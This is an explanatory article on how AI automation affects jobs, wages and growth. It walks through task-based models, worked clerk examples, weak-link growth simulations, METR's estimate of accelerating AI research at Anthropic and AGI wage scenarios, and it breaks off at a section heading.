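# Job displacement and productivity gains from rapid AI automation

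## How automation can destroy jobs and raise living standards at the same time

Automation moves tasks from people to machines or software. Power looms took over weaving, accounting programs took over ledger arithmetic, and AI systems built on large language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text) are now taking over parts of office work, such as answering customers' questions, summarising documents and writing code. When a machine does a task more cheaply than a person did, the same population can produce more with the same resources, and average living standards can rise. But the person who used to do the task may lose the job, or keep it and earn less.

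Economists have argued about the balance for two centuries. By 1821 David Ricardo thought that machinery could put people out of work for a long time. Jean-Baptiste Say replied that they would find other work once the market had time to adjust. Both outcomes are possible, but neither man could say how much of either to expect from a given machine. With AI, it is still hard to predict how many people will lose work or pay, how soon they will find other work, and how much of the gain will reach people who work for a living.

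### The task model

Much current research starts from the model in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), which their *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) explains most plainly. Older models assumed that technology makes all labour, or all capital, more productive. Acemoglu and Restrepo start instead from tasks, units of work that either a person or a machine can do. Making a shirt, for example, takes design, spinning, weaving and dyeing, as well as accounting, marketing and transport. The effect on workers depends on whether people or machines do each task.

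The model places tasks on a line of length one, ordered by how good people are at them compared with machines. Machines can do every task up to a boundary, I, and only people can do the tasks between I and the top of the line, N. In the simplest version of the model, people therefore do a share N − I of the work. Automation shrinks that share by raising I. Inventing new tasks that suit people increases it by raising N, while the oldest tasks drop off the bottom of the line.

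Automation then acts on the demand for labour in two opposed ways. The displacement effect is the fall in demand when machines take over what people did. The productivity effect is the rise in demand when cheaper production raises output and spending, so that firms need more of the work people still do. An accounting identity keeps track of both:

wage bill = value added × labour share

Value added is the value of an industry's output minus the cost of the materials and services it buys, and the labour share is the part of value added paid to workers as wages and benefits. Automation raises value added and lowers the labour share, so the total paid to workers can rise or fall.

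Machines that do a job much more cheaply than people threaten workers less than machines that are only slightly cheaper, because the productivity effect is proportional to the money saved. A machine that saves little displaces just as much labour but barely lowers prices. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies". Their example in 2019 was automated customer service, which may no longer fit the description because language models have improved since then.

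New tasks are the other source of demand. They give people new work (the reinstatement effect), and in the model they always raise both labour demand and the labour share. Autor and Thompson (2026) note in *Beyond Job Displacement* that US statistical agencies did not recognise web designer as a job before 1990 or data scientist before 2018. According to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, 18% of US workers between 2011 and 2023 held jobs introduced since 1970. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) describe automation as "first-order bad, second-order okay" for labour, and new tasks as simply good.

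Firms create new tasks for workers partly because it is profitable. Automation tends to raise productivity by more than it raises wages, so labour becomes cheap relative to what it can produce, and firms gain more from inventing uses for it. But Acemoglu and Restrepo write in a 2018 research brief that there is no guarantee this incentive is strong enough for new tasks to keep pace with automation. Their estimates for the United States suggest that it has weakened. From 1947 to 1987, displacement cut labour demand by about 0.48% a year and reinstatement added back 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, the figures were 0.70% and 0.35%. They inferred these numbers from changes in each industry's labour share that wages and capital costs could not explain, and they concede that changes in employers' bargaining power or profit margins could distort the result. New tasks make a large difference in *Simulating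 a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), where the labour share settles near 40% if none appear and near 60% if they keep pace with automation.

### Why people lose jobs one bundle at a time

The model is about tasks, but employers hire people for jobs, and a job is a bundle of tasks. In Autor and Thompson's example, a plumber diagnoses problems, estimates costs, orders supplies and explains the trouble to the customer, as well as fixing the pipe. A machine that did one of these tasks would not replace the plumber. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, drew from this the hopeful conclusion that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the other 10%, and do far more of it. Gans answers in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the job could equally shrink, with fewer people needed to do what remains.

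Which of these happens depends partly on how easily a job's tasks can be separated. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks. If a firm can split them cheaply, AI takes over one and the human job narrows, which hurts workers once lower prices no longer increase demand much. If splitting them is expensive, AI helps with one task and the worker stays. Radiology seems to be the second kind of job. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that radiologists would be displaced, but a talk summarised by Princeton BCF describes the specialty as hiring in record numbers, because radiologists also talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases.

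A job's risk also depends on how many tasks it involves. Imas points out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that a firm gains far more from automating the last human task in a job than from automating one of twenty, because it can stop paying the wage only when no human tasks remain. On that reasoning, the long-haul truck driver, whose job is mostly driving, is in more danger than the management consultant, even though AI already affects half a dozen of the consultant's tasks. A reader who replied to the essay suggested that workers in complicated jobs might grow more valuable for years as AI takes over task after task, and then lose their jobs suddenly when it takes over the last.

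### A worked example: the office of 100 clerks

Suppose an office of 100 clerks handles insurance claims. Each claim takes one hour, and competition keeps the price of handling a claim equal to its labour cost. AI now takes over 30% of the hours, at no cost.

Each claim needs 0.7 of an hour, so the price also falls to 0.7 of its old level. How many more claims customers bring depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. With a constant elasticity, the number of claims rises to 0.7^(−e) times its old level. The office needs that many claims times 0.7 of an hour each, so

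employment = 100 × 0.7^(−e) × 0.7 = 100 × 0.7^(1−e)

| Elasticity of demand (e) | Price per claim | Claims handled (before: 100) | Clerks employed (before: 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 120 | 84 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 143 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 204 | 143 |

The technology is identical in all three rows, but the office cuts sixteen clerks in one case and hires 43 more in another because customers differ in how much more they buy when the price falls. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derived the general rule that if price equals the wage divided by output per worker, higher productivity adds jobs in the industry when e, the price elasticity of demand, is above one and removes them when e is below one.

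Elasticity also changes as prices fall. Bessen attributes this to people valuing some uses of a product far more than others. While cloth is expensive, they buy it only for the most valuable uses, and each price cut makes many more uses worth paying for. Once cloth is cheap, most of those uses are already met, and a further cut increases sales only a little. In nineteenth-century America, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so employment grew, though it later collapsed. An elasticity measured today may therefore be a poor guide to how demand will respond after AI has cut a price by half.

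The example leaves out a good deal, including the cost of the AI. If the AI costs a third as much as the labour it replaces, the price falls only to 0.8, and employment comes to 78, 88 and 109 clerks in the three rows. The break-even elasticity rises from 1 to about 1.6. With a so-so technology, where the AI costs almost as much as the clerks' time did, the price hardly moves and the office keeps about 70 clerks whatever the elasticity.

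The table also leaves out the rest of the economy. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers spend 16% less on claims handling, a saving equal to the pay of the 16 clerks who left. They can spend that money on other things, which someone has to produce. At an elasticity of 2, the pay of the 43 extra clerks comes from money that customers used to spend elsewhere. So neither row shows the effect on total employment. That effect also depends on where the spending goes. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that households tend to spend a growing share of extra income on services such as health care, and a shrinking share on cars and fridges.

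The example also goes from 100 clerks to 84 in one step, without showing how long the change takes or what happens to the other 16. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, thinks that automation might not cause mass unemployment but may well force people into disruptive moves to new industries that need different skills. In poorer countries, many displaced workers may never appear in the unemployment figures. Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, model a Latin American economy in which informal work without legal protection absorbs workers when AI replaces them in registered jobs.

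People fare worse in a more detailed simulation than in the clerks' office example. In *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), AI workers compete with people for jobs, including the new ones that growing firms create. At an elasticity of 1.5, where the simple formula predicts about 120 clerks, unemployment in the simulation rises by 7.2 percentage points. The increase is below one point only when elasticity is 4 or higher. In both cases, AI does about a third of the work.

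### Five outcomes that people often confuse

"AI took the job" can describe at least five different events, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

A firm can automate a task and keep the same workers. Clerks who used to type up claims, for example, can check them instead or handle more of them.

A firm can also leave a post empty when someone quits or retires. The person who would have got the job, often someone young, loses out, but layoff counts don't include that loss. Reduced hiring can lower employment more than layoffs do. In the low-elasticity case of *Displacement Is Endogenous*, 21.6 fewer people have work at the end of an average run, and reduced hiring accounts for 13.0 of them. Layoffs account for the other 8.6. Firms dismiss 22 workers, but most of them find work again.

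A layoff ends the job of a particular person, who then bears the costs of searching and perhaps of starting again lower down.

Pay can fall while employment rises, or the reverse, so job counts alone don't show how workers fared. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two occupations that, some forty years ago, seemed equally likely to be eliminated by computers. Accounting clerks' wages rose 39% while their employment fell 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell 13% while their employment rose 175%. Software took over the easy parts of the accounting clerks' job, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and left harder work that fewer people could do. Scanners and inventory systems took over the hard parts of the inventory clerks' job, tracking and pricing, and left counting and shelving, which almost anyone could do. The paper found the same pattern across US occupations.

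Finally, the labour share can fall even if nobody's wage does. In the office where AI costs a third of the labour it replaces, clerks earn the same hourly wage as before, but they receive 87.5 cents of each dollar customers pay instead of the whole dollar, and the AI supplier receives the rest. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates the labour share as compensation divided by the current-dollar value of output. BLS's *Estimating the US labor share* explains that its main series includes benefits as well as wages but excludes government, farms and non-profit institutions, so it covers about three-quarters of the economy. The share was 54.1% in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. That figure alone doesn't show whether pay fell or just grew more slowly than output.

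### Productivity and exposure

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, while total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to the combined inputs of labour and capital. In the clerks' office, labour productivity rises by 43% whatever the AI costs, because each claim takes 0.7 of an hour. TFP also rises by 43% if the AI is free, but by only 25% if it costs a third as much as the labour it replaces, and by roughly nothing if it costs as much as that labour. Labour productivity can therefore jump even when firms have only replaced people with equally expensive machines, so TFP comes closer to measuring what society gains. BLS reports that in 2025 output in the US private business sector grew 2.6% and combined inputs grew 1.7%, which left TFP growth of 0.8%.

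AI exposure scores estimate how much of an occupation's work current AI can do or speed up. The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. It counts a task as exposed if a language-model tool would cut the time the task takes by at least half without loss of quality. By that test, 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% have at least half.

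People regularly read these exposure scores as forecasts of job loss. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, posted a ranking of exposed occupations online as a weekend project and then had to explain, as Imas recounts, that it was a quick machine-made measure of how digital each job is. The scores are also less reliable than their use suggests. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication that gave the 2023 scoring rules to three newer models and got average exposure levels that differed 3.6-fold. Even a perfect score would not be enough to forecast job loss. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) stresses that exposure does not establish that a firm will adopt AI, that it will hand over a given task, or that a worker will lose a job.

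### The lump of labour fallacy

When automation lowers prices, businesses usually sell more, and customers usually spend what they save on other things, which creates work elsewhere. The lump of labour fallacy is the belief that the amount of work is fixed, so that every hour of work a machine takes on is an hour lost to people. In the clerks' office, this would mean assuming that lower prices don't increase demand (an elasticity of zero), so 30 clerks lose their jobs, and that customers never spend the money they save.

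But rejecting the fallacy implies only that the amount of work can grow, not that the work will pay as well as before. Thirty displaced clerks may all find jobs in occupations that many others can also do, and push down the pay of everyone already there. Something close to this happened to inventory clerks, whose jobs became far more numerous but paid less. In the task model, too, a so-so technology can reduce the demand for labour while output rises, and if everyone still finds work, they find it at a lower wage.

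People who lose their jobs to automation may not get the new ones it creates. Autor and Thompson reject both the lump of labour and what they call the "lump of expertise", the idea that people will run out of new things to become expert in. But they worry that valuable new kinds of work may come too slowly, or demand too much training, to make up for what displaced workers have lost. Displaced factory workers, for example, rarely became programmers. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Wabenga Yango, 2026) presents a more optimistic model, in which better AI raises wages unless it can replace labour far more easily than standard estimates imply. It is disputed whether such estimates will hold for AI that keeps taking on new kinds of work.

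No single kind of evidence can settle the question. Models show what follows from a set of assumptions, but can't establish whether those assumptions are true. History covers the whole process, including the growth of occupations nobody foresaw, but the machines involved were not AI. Experiments can isolate AI's effect on a worker's output, though they usually end before customers and competitors respond. Payroll records track real jobs and pay, but it is hard to separate the effect of AI from everything else that affects hiring. Gans also notes that a job can change a great deal while its payroll entry stays the same. National statistics cover nearly everyone, so they can hide a severe loss in one occupation.

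## Growth models in which some work stays with people

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) uses the task model to estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP) in the United States by no more than 0.66% over ten years. AI company leaders expect far more. Dario Amodei, for example, has suggested that AI could push economic growth to 10–15% a year (cited in Moll and Imas, *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, 2026). Much of the gap between these figures comes from different assumptions about how much work AI leaves to people and how much the rest of the economy depends on that work.

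### Acemoglu's estimate and the reply to it

Acemoglu relied on a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. If a task makes up 5% of an economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the same resources produce about 0.5% more. So he needed only three numbers:

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × cost saving per task

Acemoglu started with the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, which implied that AI could affect about 19.9% of the work in the economy. He combined this with a study of computer vision (software that interprets images), which found that automation would save money on only 23% of the work the software could do. Multiplying the two shares gives 4.6% of all tasks that AI could affect profitably. To estimate the savings on these tasks, he averaged the results of early experiments with AI tools and got a cut in labour costs of about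 27%. Labour is a little over half the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%.

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

Spread over a decade, that adds less than 0.07 percentage points a year. *谁想体验一把集体失业？* (Liang, 2026), an essay on economists' forecasts for AI, reports that US TFP has typically grown by 1–1.5% a year in recent decades, so an effect this small would be very hard to detect.

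Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year. They kept the formula but used other estimates of its inputs from the literature, and got results from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. The middle value was about 0.7, ten times Acemoglu's figure. Moderate differences in the inputs can produce a gap of this size, since doubling each of the three multiplies the result by eight.

The estimate that later evidence has changed most is the share of work worth automating. The vision study used 2023 costs. Training an AI system costs the same whether it serves ten workers or ten thousand, so large firms can justify the expense first, and smaller firms can follow as compute gets cheaper. *AI and Scale* (2026) includes this effect in a task model and projects that 23% of firms, employing 60% of workers, will use automated vision by 2035.

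The exposed share is unsettled because exposure scores depend heavily on which model does the scoring. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, cites an MIT estimate that AI could automate 11.7% of the labour market, and converts this to 1.2 points of productivity growth a year for a decade. That calculation treats the work as free once AI does it. With Acemoglu's cost saving of 14.4%, the same share yields productivity growth of only 1.7% over the whole decade. His figure is also dated, because it is based on tools that existed by 2023.

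So far the outcome looks closer to Acemoglu's number than to Amodei's. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth to be small. But Acemoglu's estimate relies on Hulten's theorem, which is a guide to small cost savings and becomes unreliable when a task gets nearly free. The estimate also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research.

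### An economy with weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, take up both cases. The two Stanford economists are still revising the paper. Its March draft, which supplies the figures below except where another version is named, carries a warning that the numbers may change, and Jones and Tonetti released a newer version through the National Bureau of Economic Research on 23 November. Total output in the model is

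Y = Z × [∫ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) di]^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ below 1

Yᵢ is the amount of task i that people or machines carry out, αᵢ is the weight of that task, and Z covers anything that raises the productivity of all tasks at once. The integral sums over a continuous range of tasks. Most of the argument depends on σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another.

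When σ is 0.5 and all tasks have equal weight, the formula shrinks to one that is easy to work by hand:

Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …)

If ten tasks are each done ten times a day, output is 1. If a machine makes the first task unlimited, its term drops to zero and output rises to 1.11. If machines make nine of the tasks unlimited, output rises to 10 and no further, because the last task, called a weak link, is still done only ten times a day.

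The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) illustrates it with computing. A desktop computer holds 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but no one's productivity has risen that much. The computer inverts a matrix instantly, but a person still has to decide which one it should invert.

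The evidence suggests that σ is below one. Most of the estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite for how easily capital replaces labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that σ must be lower than those estimates, which also reflect tasks moving from people to machines, and they settle on 0.3. Computers' share of income in the US private business sector also suggests a low σ. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%, because the price of computing fell faster than its use grew. If computing could easily replace everything else, its share should have risen.

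Within a single task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, and the firm uses whichever is cheaper. It automates the task when

machine output per hour / machine rental ≥ worker output per hour / wage

Suppose a clerk earns $40 an hour and handles one insurance claim in that time, while an AI system that rents for $100 an hour handles two. A claim costs $40 with the clerk and $50 with the system, so the firm keeps the clerk. Once the system handles 2.5 claims an hour, the costs are equal and the firm switches. If the clerk's wage rose, the firm would switch sooner.

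The firm saves nothing when it first replaces the clerk with a machine, so every machine in this model starts out as what Acemoglu and Restrepo call a so-so technology. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving while the clerk improves little. If the machine improves 3.6% a year faster than the clerk, after twenty years it does the job for about half what the clerk would cost, assuming the wage and the machine's rental price stay the same.

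### What would have happened without new automation since 1950

The figure of 3.6% is Jones and Tonetti's estimate for US private business since 1950. They split TFP growth into a baseline, which covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else that has nothing to do with machines, and a boost from machines:

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

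1.2% ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

Almost all of the growth comes from the boost. A baseline near zero is plausible because the official data already exclude the effect of more schooling. As a thought experiment, Jones and Tonetti compare a graduate today with a graduate of 1950, each writing an essay without a computer, and guess that today's graduate would not do much better.

They then ask what would have happened if firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had not used them for any more tasks. By their measure, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Had the share stayed at 33%, those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen from about a third to almost nothing, and further improvements in machines would have had little effect. At least 87% of the TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. In the industries where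 they hold the share of tasks done by machines at its 1987 level, the loss ranges from 20% of TFP growth in computers to 57% in motor vehicles.

These results depend on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call heroic. Nobody has records of which tasks firms automated in which decade, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the tasks in each sector and estimate how far each had been automated at different dates. On that evidence, firms automate about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate were half that, the estimated lead of machines over people would fall from 3.6% a year to 0.1%, and the account of past growth would no longer hold. The results also depend on σ. The loss is 57% when σ is 0.1 and 134% when it is 0.5, and a loss of 134% would mean that productivity fell. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 as their main case in the January slides. It seems fair to conclude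 that automation contributed a large part of past growth, but the exact figure of 87% deserves much less confidence.

### What if software were free?

The same production function gives an answer to a question that Hulten's theorem can't handle. Suppose AI makes some tasks completely free and unlimited, and nothing else changes. If those tasks accounted for a share s of all income beforehand, output rises by the factor

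(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is one, so output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s). Software is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. In the ten-task example, making one task free multiplied output by 1/0.9, a gain of 11%. If half of all income went to the tasks that AI made free, output would double.

| Share of income going to the tasks that become free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
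|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| 33% (half of all pay) | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| 50% | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

The middle row is Jones and Tonetti's rough approximation of all cognitive work, which they define as work a person can do remotely with a computer. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of that pays for cognitive tasks. Their own figure for σ = 0.3 is 18%, slightly below what the formula gives. At σ = 1, where no task is essential, every entry in the table would be infinite.

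So the most striking conclusion, that perfect AI for office work would make the country less than a fifth richer, depends on σ, a parameter that economists know only roughly and whose preferred value has changed. The January slides put the gain from free cognitive work at 50%. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a calculation from the published version of Jones's essay in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, now assumed to be half of all inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. That gain matches a σ of 0.2.

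These are all one-off gains. An 18% rise spread over ten years would add about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth during that decade and nothing afterwards. The calculation also excludes any help that free software might give to invention.

### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti add research to their model by having the economy spend a fixed share of its output each year on the search for new ideas. These ideas improve machines, but improve people only slightly. As machines improve, they become cheaper than people at more tasks, so output rises and the research budget rises with it. Research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so automating production also automates the search for ideas. Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel. It slows because ideas get harder to find as they accumulate, and because the tasks still left to people limit the output available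 for research.

In the first of two simulations, AI continues past patterns, and machines improve 3.6% a year faster than people, as they have across private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than if growth had stayed constant.

In the second, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the gap between machines and people has been 9.5% a year. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. No real economy can have infinite income, so that date is best read as the point where the model no longer applies. The 4.2% starting rate is also counterfactual, at about twice the average US growth rate over the past 150 years.

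Long-run growth depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve. If machines can do everything at some price, growth explodes. Models by Restrepo and by Korinek and Suh start from that possibility. In the first simulation, however, the two paths are almost indistinguishable for about 75 years, until the last few tasks begin to matter.

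A single number, Φ (phi), sums up the strength of the flywheel. Below one, growth settles at a steady rate in the end. Above one, it keeps accelerating. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula:

Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / initial growth of total output

Continuing past patterns: (0.5% + 1.43 × 1.7%) / 3% ≈ 1

Like the computer industry: (0.5% + 1.43 × 4%) / 3% ≈ 2

A more exact calculation gives 0.95 for the first case, which is so close to one that a small change in the automation rate would make growth eventually explode instead of stabilizing. The slow pace is less sensitive to such changes. Even with Φ at 2, the flywheel takes about forty years to remove the weak links.

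### Objections to the model

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the two camps' disagreement largely to how seriously each takes bottlenecks. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones, the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Jones's fastest scenario, in a version revised in the spring, reaches 13%.

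One of the blogger's complaints is that the model has a fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti concede this but defend the choice. In the model, every task is something people have always done, such as tilling the soil, and only the method changes, from working by hand to using an ox to using a GPS-guided tractor. They also tried a version in which new goods bring new tasks, and say it made many of the same predictions but was much more complicated. The simplification matters more for workers than for growth because it leaves out the reinstatement effect.

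A fixed list may also miss what happens when firms reorganise around AI. A firm can remove a weak link by reorganising so that it no longer needs the task. An insurer that pays small claims automatically from sensor data, for example, doesn't need a person or a machine to interview the claimant. Jones and Tonetti's procedures cover new ways of doing a task, but not eliminating it. According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds*, Alex Imas and co-authors argue that the timing of AI's economic effects may depend on when AI becomes competent at individual tasks and, separately, when it can handle coordination within firms. If AI can handle coordination early, a history of firms automating one task at a time is a poor guide to its effects. But reorganising also takes time, and the Conversable Economist post lists organisational and political change among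 the possible weak links.

The blogger's main objection concerns the pace of automation. The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have affected them much, and a trend fitted to tractors and spreadsheets may not hold for systems that apply what they learn from one task to another. The blogger expects that robots will match a typical human worker by about 2030, that the remaining weak links will be things like energy supply, and that σ will no longer matter for labour. The blogger thinks Jones's model would produce growth rates like those in the post under these assumptions, which would mean the disagreement is over the model's inputs.

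Jones answers such forecasts by pointing out that electricity and computers each took about fifty years to change the economy, and that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after the robot-car race that the US defence research agency DARPA held in 2005. Jones and Tonetti's list of work likely to stay with people for at least several decades includes helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. The blogger's case for robots relies on benchmarks of cognitive work and makes the large assumption that progress there will carry over to physical work. Seventy years of averages can't rule that out, though, because the technology arrived only at the end of that period.

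Moll and Imas take a position between the two sides. They describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in capabilities is already under way, but they consider annual growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years. They think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline, which is at least double the historical rate. In the published version of his essay, Jones allows that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links.

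### Is the flywheel already turning faster?

The AI industry offers a partial test. In autumn 2026, the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It used internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing, along with about fifteen employee interviews. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

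Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from other developers lowered the multiple to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

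In Jones and Tonetti's first simulation, economic growth takes about half a century to rise by a quarter. A weakness of the model is that it automates research only as fast as everything else. AI research is mostly cognitive work done on computers, and its automation appears to be well ahead of the rest of the economy. One company seems to have doubled its rate of progress in about a year, although that progress was measured by benchmark scores, which aren't directly comparable to economic output.

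How much that matters for growth depends on whether the speedup spreads beyond AI research. If AI research only produces better software, the table above applies, and the gain is a few percent. If it also doubled the rate at which firms everywhere automate human tasks, from 1.7% to 3.4% a year, the rough formula would put Φ at about 1.8, near the computer-industry case. With METR's lower multiple of 1.4, Φ would be 1.3, still above one. A naive extrapolation, as Mowshowitz (2026) calls it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that fully self-improving AI may be less than a year away. Such a system would still have to build and pay for many robots before it could rewire houses. METR's evidence suggests the first simulation is too slow for AI research, but it doesn't show how quickly automation of physical and personal work will follow.

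### What weak links do to wages

In this model, human work earns the most because it is scarce. As machines take over tasks, people put more labour into each remaining task, and each becomes more valuable because the automated ones have become cheap. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share of tasks done by people fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, while their share of income fell only from 65% to 58%.

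Average pay can keep rising while AI takes over most of what people do. In the middle case of the first simulation, where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, capital's share of income stays near 37% and wages grow about as fast as output. Nearly all income eventually goes to labour if people must always do 3% of tasks, and to capital if machines can do everything. These paths look alike for decades, so we can't tell from today's labour share which one the economy will follow.

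Jones argues that AI can raise pay in a job it automates only partly, such as radiology, but lowers it in one it automates completely, such as driving for Uber. The model can't represent the driver's loss because its workers are interchangeable, always employed, and able to move between tasks at no cost. In the model, a driver whose work is automated moves immediately to another job, such as electrician or kindergarten teacher, at the going wage.

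*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which people whom AI displaces from cognitive work must search for jobs in other occupations, and some are unemployed while they search. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, and Jones has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June to work for Anthropic as a paid employee. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year, while labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% and nearly one in five cognitive workers has no job.

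## Growth models in which AI can do all work

In Jones and Tonetti's model, people keep earning well as long as there are essential tasks that machines can't do. Two other papers examine what happens to pay when AI can do every task, which is roughly what economists mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) finds that wages collapse, while *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) finds that average wages end up at least as high as before AGI. In both papers, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. The papers disagree less about wages than it seems, because they compare the final wage with different starting points.

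### A race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh break work into pieces much smaller than the tasks that occupational databases list. Teaching an economics class, for example, involves recalling theories, producing speech and reading students' expressions. They rank these pieces by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Adding up a column of numbers needs very little, while walking over uneven ground needs a great deal, although people find it easy. At any moment machines can do every piece that needs less than a certain amount of computation, and Korinek and Suh assume that this limit rises exponentially, as computing power has.

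In these models, unlike in Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, new kinds of work don't give people lasting protection from automation. Korinek and Suh expect new jobs to appear, but they think each one combines tasks that already exist. Writing prompts for an AI system, for example, means deciding on a goal, drafting a request, reading the reply and judging it. Once machines can do all the existing tasks, they can also do any new job that combines them.

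Whether any work remains for people depends largely on whether the complexity of human work has an upper limit. The brain's finite computing capacity suggests that there is a limit, in which case machines eventually reach it. If there is no limit, or if societies reserve some jobs for people, such as judge or priest, some tasks always remain.

As in Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is essential, and people and machines are perfect substitutes within any task that machines can do. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, in units that do the same amount of work. Workers are scarce, and earn more than machines, as long as

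K / Φ > L / (1 − Φ)

Automation spreads capital over more tasks and crowds workers into the fewer tasks that only people can do. When the amount of capital per automated task equals the amount of labour per remaining task, some workers start doing the same tasks as machines, and their wage drops to what a unit of capital earns.

One of Korinek and Suh's illustrations has ten times as much capital as labour and an elasticity of substitution of 0.2. Their formulas give these results, with output and wages set to 1 before any automation:

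| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 | 9% |

In the model, wages rise almost sevenfold and then lose 85% of their peak value before machines can do the last 9% of tasks. So essential work that only people can do keeps wages high only if there is also enough capital. If people kept 3% of tasks for ever, as in one of Jones and Tonetti's cases, workers would stay scarce only while the economy had more than 32 times as much capital as labour.

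The table holds capital fixed, but in practice automation makes capital more profitable, so people invest more. The extra machines make workers scarce again. Wages then rise or fall depending on whether automation or investment moves faster.

### How fast automation would have to be

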